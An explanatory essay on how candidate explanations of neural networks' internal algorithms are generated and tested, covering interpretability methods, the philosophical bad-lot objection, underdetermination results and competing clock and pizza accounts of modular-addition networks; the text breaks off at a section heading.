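# Where hypotheses about a neural network's internal algorithm come from, and how their source biases what is found

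## What an explanation of a network's algorithm is, and where candidates come from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. They propose an account of what the network computes, then run experiments to check it. These experiments can test only the accounts that someone or something has proposed. People used to propose nearly all of them, but statistical procedures now generate many and language models generate some. The proposed accounts may cover a narrower range than what networks actually do, and the search for evidence may favour whichever plausible account came first.

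### What there is to explain

A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored constants called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. That new list is the layer's activation for the given input. Engineers choose the layers and the training data, but not the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The weights start out random. An automatic procedure then compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

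A network can learn a definite algorithm that no person wrote down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to add numbers in a cycle, like hours on a clock face. Its method relied on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers below 100 and always outputs their correct sum. It would give the same outputs whether it added column by column and carried the one, looked up each sum in a stored table of all 10,000 answers, or used a method nobody has thought of.

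Anyone with a network's weights can print out every multiplication it performs, but Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that this doesn't answer practical questions, such as whether the network will cope with a certain kind of input. Researchers want a shorter explanation, stated in meaningful intermediate quantities, that is still true to the arithmetic. The computation that the network actually carries out is called its mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes the word from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. An explanation also has a scope, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it relative to a behaviour and a set of examples. For instance, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni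 and Tegmark, 2025) found a sharp break at 100 in how the language model GPT-J represents numbers, so an explanation of how it adds two-digit numbers may not apply to longer ones.

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and researchers usually look for meaning in directions through that space. A feature is a property of the input that they think the network represents, usually as one of these directions. In the adding network, "the first number ends in 6" could be a feature. Williams and colleagues complain that the word sometimes means the property and sometimes the internal part that carries it, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among the things called features. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the property. A circuit is a subset of the network's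 components that together carry out one task, such as the parts that bring 36 and 59 to the same place and the parts that combine them.

Researchers do most of the checking with two tools. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from a middle layer whether the sum exceeds 50, that layer contains the information, but the network may never use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require.

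In an intervention, researchers change or remove part of the network's internal state to see how the output changes. For example, they can run the adding network on 36 + 59, save the activation that might hold the first number, and paste it into the same spot during a run on 12 + 59. If the output moves from 71 to 95, something in that activation matters. The result may not show exactly what the activation does, which is why Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. When a researcher switches off a component, later components sometimes compensate, so the measured effect mixes that component's contribution with the rest of the network's reaction.

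### Three sources of candidates

A hypothesis source is the person or method that a candidate explanation comes from. In research on addition, some candidate explanations come from people and others from a sparse dictionary, and the two kinds look quite different.

Researchers often start from the task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method in which they write down a simple step-by-step model that might explain the behaviour, look for internal parts of the network that could play the role of its variables, and swap their values to check. The candidate models can come from linguistics or cognitive science. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the guess is that it adds the first two, holds the third separately and then combines them. On the inputs 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. If that value replaced the intermediate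 sum in a run on 1, 3, 5, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14 instead of the usual 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If copying the activation of one particular hidden unit from the first run into the second does produce 14, the result supports the guess. But a large network has an astronomical number of places to try, and a researcher who tries the wrong ones can miss real structure.

Candidates can also come from known mathematics. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three language models with six to eight billion weights add numbers up to 99. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves, to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system is base 10, and a linear term for the number's overall size. The activation for a number *a* is then roughly a fixed matrix times nine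 quantities: *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the four periods *T*. As *a* increases, these quantities trace a kind of helix.

For the adding step, the researchers borrowed the Clock algorithm from earlier work on small networks. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, it starts at 6 and turns nine steps to reach 5, the last digit of 95. To test the helix, they replaced the real activation in GPT-J with the nine-quantity fit. At the best layer, the fit raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. So the data suggested most of the helix, but the period of 100 and the algorithm depended heavily on what the researchers already knew.

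Researchers can build a sparse dictionary without first making a guess about the task. A program collects activations from a very large number of inputs and learns a list of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually do this by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. For each direction, a researcher gathers the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model reads them and writes a label, which is a hypothesis about what the direction represents.

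Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a relative of the SAE with 30 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which features fed which as the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match the traced paths. Lindsey and colleagues treat such a trace as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of journal citations, where the model had to supply a year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the feature's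 label.

The helix and the two paths may be more similar than they appear, since a circle of period 10 encodes the last digit and a straight line encodes rough size. But the two teams studied different models, so neither result confirms or rules out the other.

A language-model agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments with tools over several steps. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), the agent inspects a component's activations, writes a short claim about what the component does, then writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the claim. If the claim is refuted, it goes back into the agent's instructions and the agent tries again, up to three rounds per component. Revision can change the answer substantially. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in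 Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), one feature's first label concerned "knowledge and understanding" of technology, but after a few rounds of tests the agent identified informal French as the main trigger.

Most projects mix these sources. Researchers decide how many directions a dictionary may have and what text it learns from, and the choice of text affects which directions it learns. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat had one. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand before drawing their diagrams. Researchers also choose the tasks, and Sharkey and colleagues note a tendency to choose ones that are easy to define and study.

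Agents depend on people in similar ways. Khan and colleagues gave their agent an already located circuit and a library of ready-made measurements and interventions. They withheld their own list of five component roles until the agent had finished testing its hypotheses, because seeing it earlier would have constrained the agent's reasoning. They also left out a famous circuit because the agent might have remembered its published explanation. The agent that found the informal French was explaining a direction from a sparse dictionary, so people, the dictionary and a language model all contributed to that label.

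### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Sometimes researchers never think of the right explanation. Suppose the adding network uses two parallel paths, but the researchers have considered only column addition and a stored table. Careful experiments can show which of these two fits better, but more experiments on the same two won't lead them to the right explanation. This limitation is clearest with probes. Someone must define a concept and label examples of it before training a probe, so the probe can find only what someone was already looking for.

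In other cases, the right explanation is among the candidates, but the tests favour a rival. Column addition and parallel paths both predict 95, so a correct answer supports them equally, but a researcher who prefers one may count the answer as a success for that one. The choice of test cases can also favour the wrong explanation. Suppose someone believes that a unit detects sums ending in 5 and tests it only on such sums. The unit responds every time, but so would a unit that responds to every multiple of 5.

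Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one's hypothesis predicts "yes". Peter Wason's rule-guessing experiment is the classic example. The strategy resembles confirmation bias, which means seeking or weighing evidence so as to favour the hypothesis already held, but it is sometimes the efficient choice. If a unit is inactive on nearly all inputs, testing it on random inputs will reveal little about what it detects. Researchers also sometimes give up their first idea. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes on reaching the end of a line. They found instead that features for candidate rhyme words were active before the line began, and that intervening on those features changed the odds of the final word.

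An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried their helix on five tasks besides *a* + *b*. On three of them (dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation), it did worse than a generic compression of the activations, which suggests the model's representation of numbers has further structure that the helix leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on those prompts it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

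All of these can look alike from outside, because in each case the explanation predicts some things well and others badly. To tell them apart, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning a correct explanation that is known because somebody built the network or the data to have it. Naturally trained networks don't have this. One way to get it is to compile a short program into a network's weights, and the researcher can then check whether a method recovers the program.

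### What "narrower" can mean

A source's hypothesis space, the set of explanations it could propose, can be too small because the source has too few concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose coining new words for the machines' concepts. The addition example makes this premise plausible. "Something near 36 plus something near 60" is a clumsy description of what seems to be a basic step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, and probably nobody would have thought to probe for it.

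Or the explanations may be too restricted in form. A sparse dictionary describes activations one direction at a time, but a circle takes at least two directions to describe. A dictionary might well return ten separate features for the ten possible last digits, each with an accurate label, without showing that the digits sit in order around a circle. The Clock algorithm depends on that order, and better labels would not reveal it. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the method's known limits, because it treats features as an unstructured collection and leaves their geometry unexplained.

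Researchers may also choose the wrong unit of study. They have to decide before any analysis whether to look at neurons, directions, circuits or something else, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a wrong choice will make the later analysis fail. Studying neurons one at a time, for example, reveals little if the network spreads its information across many of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for mechanisms in the network's weights instead of its activations, and defines them as vectors in weight space. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Researchers could still read task information from the population of cells in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective ones, but manipulating single units in some image networks changed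 the output.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study both cells and whole organisms without asking which is the real level. The useful way to divide a network depends on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. If they are right, a hypothesis space can be too narrow only for a particular purpose. We can still test whether a source's explanations predict what a network will do on new inputs or under untried interventions.

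## What mathematics and philosophy say about testing a limited set of hypotheses

A team that perfectly tested a list of explanations for the adding network would still learn only how those explanations compare with one another. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what we can conclude from such a comparison. Since 2025, researchers have proved that versions of this problem arise in neural networks and have measured them.

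### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation means believing an explanation because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as frequent in everyday and scientific reasoning. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that all the available explanations may be false, so the best one may be only the best of a bad lot. Dellsén points out in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that being good at ranking explanations doesn't solve this problem, because the true one may not be among them. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, argue in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that even if the best possible explanation were always true, people can choose only among those they "have actually come up with", so the inference needs an extra premise about what those explanations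 include.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. In it, the adding network could use column addition, a stored table or two parallel paths, and every explanation that has been proposed starts with equal probability. An intervention then produces a result that had a probability of 0.6 under column addition, 0.2 under a stored table and 0.95 under parallel paths. By Bayes' rule, each proposed explanation's new probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all the proposed explanations. If nobody has proposed parallel paths, column addition ends at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If somebody has, column addition ends at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.95) = 34%, and parallel paths lead with 54%.

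Now suppose that the team collects five independent results, all with these same likelihoods:

| Explanation | Two on the list, 1 result | Two on the list, 5 results | Three on the list, 1 result | Three on the list, 5 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 75% | 99.6% | 34% | 9% |
| Stored table | 25% | 0.4% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Parallel paths | not proposed | not proposed | 54% | 91% |

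More evidence of the same kind makes the team with the short list more confident in the wrong answer. The team is still right that one result favours column addition over the table by three to one, which is true on either list. But 75% is the chance that column addition is true given that one of the two listed explanations is true, and the team is mistaken if it reads the figure as the overall chance. It could set aside some probability for "something else", but it would then need to know how likely the result was under an explanation nobody has described.

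Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, proposed a similar solution. He suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, because the two cover every possibility. Dellsén replies with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. A break-in explains the scene and its negation explains nothing, so the break-in wins automatically, as would any other story that accounted for the furniture. Jonah Schupbach defends inference to the best explanation by arguing that a form of inference need only preserve the quality of its inputs and shouldn't be blamed for poor ones. Dellsén rejects that too, but anyone who accepts it still has to ask where the inputs came from.

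Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) imagines waking up to a filthy kitchen in a flat he shares with two roommates. He is angry with one of them, immediately concludes that this roommate did it, and never considers the other. Requiring an explanation to be plausible doesn't block this conclusion, because any roommate sometimes makes a mess. Requiring it to clearly beat its rivals doesn't block it either, because he has thought of none. He might even think of seven explanations before the one that matters. Davey calls this an easy bad lot, because he would have thought of the other roommate after a few minutes of calm reflection.

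In a hard bad lot, belief in the best available explanation isn't justified even though the experts have done all the thinking anyone could ask of them. In the 1820s, physicists conceded that Fresnel's wave theory was the best available explanation of many optical effects, yet many withheld belief, partly because the theory could not account for how certain substances interacted with light. Davey therefore allows someone to infer an explanation only if they are justified in believing that it is the best of those easily available and that it would stay the best if inquiry continued freely.

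Davey argues that an explanation can be tested even against rivals that nobody has imagined. He relies on Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Jean Perrin, studying the jittery motion of particles in a liquid, wanted to know whether something outside the liquid caused it. He argued, without listing the possible outside causes, that any of them would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. He looked for the pattern and found none. Interpretability researchers can sometimes do the same. If they could erase all information about the last digits from one layer of the adding network, and the network still got the last digit of the answer right, they would have ruled out every explanation in which that layer passes on the last digits, including those nobody has written down.

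Davey's rule permits the inference only late in an investigation, when people know the subject well. His example of an earlier stage is someone who has searched an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot and found nothing. Bigfoot's absence is the best explanation so far, but the searcher knows too little about the forest to say what else they might find. Researchers who study large language models are often in a similar position.

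Kyle Stanford's 2006 book argues from the history of science that scientists studying fundamental questions usually accept a theory without having conceived of serious alternatives that the same evidence supports equally well. He concludes that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the space of such alternatives (quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*). *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) defends the reply that science as a whole need not miss an alternative just because each individual scientist does. It adds that Stanford gives no evidence that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals. The first point gives interpretability researchers a reason to want several sources of hypotheses, but extra sources help only if they miss different hypotheses.

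### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations on the list can also fit the same evidence. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and we can't tell which from the total alone. Listing every possibility is easy here but usually infeasible for a neural network. However, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to make it feasible.

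Researchers have asked whether the usual criteria in interpretability single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They applied an idea from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm and the places in the network that carry out its steps. Researchers can look for either one first.

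Some researchers first search for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, then work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables, using the swapping test from the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers. They measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try, so people have proposed them by hand.

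The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute XOR. One checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, while another checks whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. They always give the same outputs, but their intermediate values differ. The researchers counted 56 such formulas up to a fixed depth.

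The researchers first tried locating circuits before explaining them. They listed every possible circuit and ran each one as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways of reading each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 45,543 complete readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also tried the reverse order, starting with two of the formulas and trying to place their variables on sets of units. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each formula. Someone who had thought of only one of these formulas could have seen it score perfectly and stopped before considering the other.

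Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers located a circuit before explaining it, and from 8 to 3,700 when they chose an explanation before locating it in the network. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

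Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two conflicting explanations, so 159 placements do not necessarily mean 159 algorithms. The tasks are also tiny. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where two explanations could predict different outputs. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four. A language model performs a vast number of tasks with the same weights, which might narrow the possible explanations considerably.

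However, the ambiguity persisted in the one larger network the team tried, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. The team argues that anyone who expects the problem to go away in larger networks has to show that it does.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers allow more freedom in where a variable may be stored. It uses causal abstraction, the theory behind the swapping tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

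A variable need not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first re-describe the activations in new coordinates. The function that does this is the alignment map, φ. It must be reversible, so that every activation has exactly one description and every description leads back to exactly one activation. A swap then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and save the activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the same layer.
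2. Compute their new coordinates, φ(*h*₁) and φ(*h*₂).
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in φ(*h*₁) with those from φ(*h*₂).
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation, and let the network finish its run from there.

In practice a computer learns φ by adjusting it until the outputs after such swaps match the algorithm as often as possible. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations without bending it. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that the swaps use values arising from actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

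- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
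- The network solves the task.

The team argues that these are mild. For instance, they prove that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keeps all inputs distinct if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge exceptions, such as networks that cannot produce every word in a large vocabulary.

The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it uses parallel paths, but somebody wants to show that it carries the one. Each pair of numbers produces a different activation in a middle layer. They can choose a map in which each coordinate has a different value for every pair, and call one of the coordinates "the carry". Its value identifies the pair, which determines whether column addition would carry, so the coordinate contains the carry along with everything else about the input.

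Next, suppose the carry coordinate from a run on 36 + 59, which has a carry, is put into a run on 12 + 34, which has none. If the network used column addition, the answer would change from 46 to 56. The mixed coordinates now hold serial numbers from two different inputs, a combination that no real input produces. The value of φ⁻¹ for this combination is still unspecified, so the designer of the map can choose an activation that makes the rest of the network output 56. Such an activation exists by assumption. Repeating this for every possible mixture gives column addition a perfect score, even though all the carrying happens in the map and none in the network.

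Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't guarantee it. They trained a small network to judge, from four inputs, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. Earlier researchers had found the same drop, which seemed to show where the network held the intermediate results. With flexible maps, the drop disappeared. Flexible maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, however, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The team suspects that its flexible map was too small in that case.

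They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The maps also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learned to do the task. An untrained network has no learned algorithm, so a perfect match is a false positive.

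A further experiment shows a limit to this freedom. The flexible maps worked on new sentences, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have exposed them. But the score was low when the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set. A map that has memorised how to handle particular names fails on others, so whether a test exposes it depends heavily on which new inputs are chosen.

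### Can researchers rule out the excess explanations?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The proof then no longer applies, and in the 410-million-weight model the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would hope. But this remedy assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each variable in a flat subspace of their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't, including recurrent networks that process sequences. They also cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers, but that case is less clear because a circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can isolate one if the researcher gives the variable two coordinates instead of one.

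Using linear maps doesn't remove the ambiguity either. These maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements by assigning variables directly to sets of units, without mixing the units' values.

Sparse dictionaries depend on similar assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and that only a few are active at once. Some designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. These assumptions limit the hypothesis space before training begins, even though the method appears to rely only on the data.

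Researchers could instead prefer the simplest explanation that passes their tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit. A simple algorithm may also need a complicated alignment map to fit the network, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade the simplicity of the algorithm against that of the map. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years ago, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. They proposed several corrections, such as penalising complex probes, but never agreed on one.

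Simplicity also depends on who is judging. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation is relative to the concepts a person already has. To someone who went to school, "carry the one" is a short explanation, while the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku take longer to describe. Someone who prefers simple explanations is assuming that the network's steps are also short to describe in human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related conjecture, that when networks generalise, the algorithms they learn are ones humans can understand. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it a precondition for the field's success.

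Perhaps researchers should accept several explanations, an option Méloux and colleagues take seriously. Physicists do so with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. If someone only needs to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so may be good enough. This approach assumes the least about how the network encodes information, but the predictions still have to hold in the cases that matter. Two explanations of XOR can agree on all four inputs and still disagree about what happens when somebody damages a unit, and the flexible maps stopped working when the names changed. A safety researcher who wants to know what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation cannot assume that rival explanations will agree there.

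Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, which consists of its own computations over its learned representations. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than matching outputs, and it would rule out many of the circuits that merely reproduce XOR. But a human explanation uses variables like "carry" rather than lists of activations, so someone still has to translate between them, and the theorem shows how much a translation can hide. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out.

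### Testing the unit of explanation

Each of these remedies assumes in advance what kind of thing the explanation will contain. Hu and colleagues would treat that assumption as a hypothesis too. Researchers tend to find a promising result at one level, such as single neurons, and then assume that the network organises the behaviour at that level. Hu and colleagues would have them test the adjacent levels. If a neuron responds selectively to some property, they can check whether the other neurons can still perform the computation without it. If a pattern across many neurons seems to matter, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

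For example, before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, both might hold redundant copies, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, it did not recover in time. So either half could sustain the activity and restore it in the other, which recordings from one half could not have shown.

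Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. For example, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, the individual features often differ while the subspaces they occupy recur. That would be a reason to doubt that the single feature is the right unit and to try the subspace instead. The measurement method needs the same scrutiny, because the results of pasting activations between runs can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use.

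Researchers can test the choice of alignment map similarly, by comparing neurons, linear maps and flexible maps on the same network. Sutter and colleagues did this with the Pythia model and were inclined to favour the linear map because its score followed the model's performance, though they admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. Hu and colleagues offer a procedure for such cases but don't prove that it works. Their candidate units (neurons, features, circuits, population patterns and changes over time) are already familiar, and they don't ask for a search of all possible levels. A researcher would have reason to look for a new kind of unit only after the familiar ones had left something unexplained.

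## Small arithmetic networks that several teams explained differently

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published conflicting explanations of networks that each performed a single task. Some did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and others combined two shuffles of a short list into one. Mathematicians had long understood both tasks, and the researchers could run every possible input and inspect every weight. Even so, most of the papers corrected or added to an earlier one. People proposed all of these explanations, so the case is a good record of how people revise hypotheses about a network.

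### The clock

Modular addition is addition around a cycle, and the modulus is the number of positions in the cycle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but needed around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

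The team concluded that the network adds by rotation. This is the clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later borrowed for GPT-J. Each number *a* sits on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round in their usual order, and other values of *k* put them in a different order. The network then takes three steps:

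1. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It multiplies these together to get the angle of the sum, using cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

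The network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. A wrong answer close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

To check this, the researchers took Fourier transforms of the weights and activations and found only a handful of strong frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

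### The pizza

The second step of the clock requires multiplying a quantity computed from *a* by one computed from *b*. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much information the network brings over from each part of the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated what a network does without it by training two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value.

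Both networks arranged the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention did not behave like the clock algorithm. Its score for the correct answer depended on the difference *a* − *b*, whereas the clock algorithm gives the correct answer the same score for every pair of numbers. In the clock algorithm, a small change to the representation of *a* should also affect the scores differently from the same change to *b*. The two effects were 99% similar in the fixed-attention network and 33% similar in the other.

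The researchers proposed that this network averages the two points and checks which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in, like a slice of pizza. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) ).

The midpoint's direction from the centre is either half the angle of the sum or exactly opposite that, and doubling it gives the angle of the sum in both cases. For example, the midpoint of 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, the function in these networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

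The score for each answer is now |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which explains why confidence depends on *a* − *b*. A single circle therefore fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks use several circles to avoid this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network got 33% of its answers right when the team kept only one circle, and 91% with three.

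For each circle separately, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. So someone who tested only the clock formula would have found that it explained most of the variance, even though the network worked differently. The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' network, which suggests that it described that network better, although the two calculations are not quite comparable. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that mixed the two algorithms, and some that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

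Later researchers sometimes started from the clock. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumes that its networks use trigonometric identities because they have attention. An analysis method can also build in such an assumption. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, and researchers took this to mean that the algorithm for multiplication was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that nearly all frequencies appeared because researchers used the Fourier transform that suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

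The reason is that multiplication can be turned into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network works with the exponents, so its waves look irregular until the numbers are put in order of their exponents.

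### One algorithm or two?

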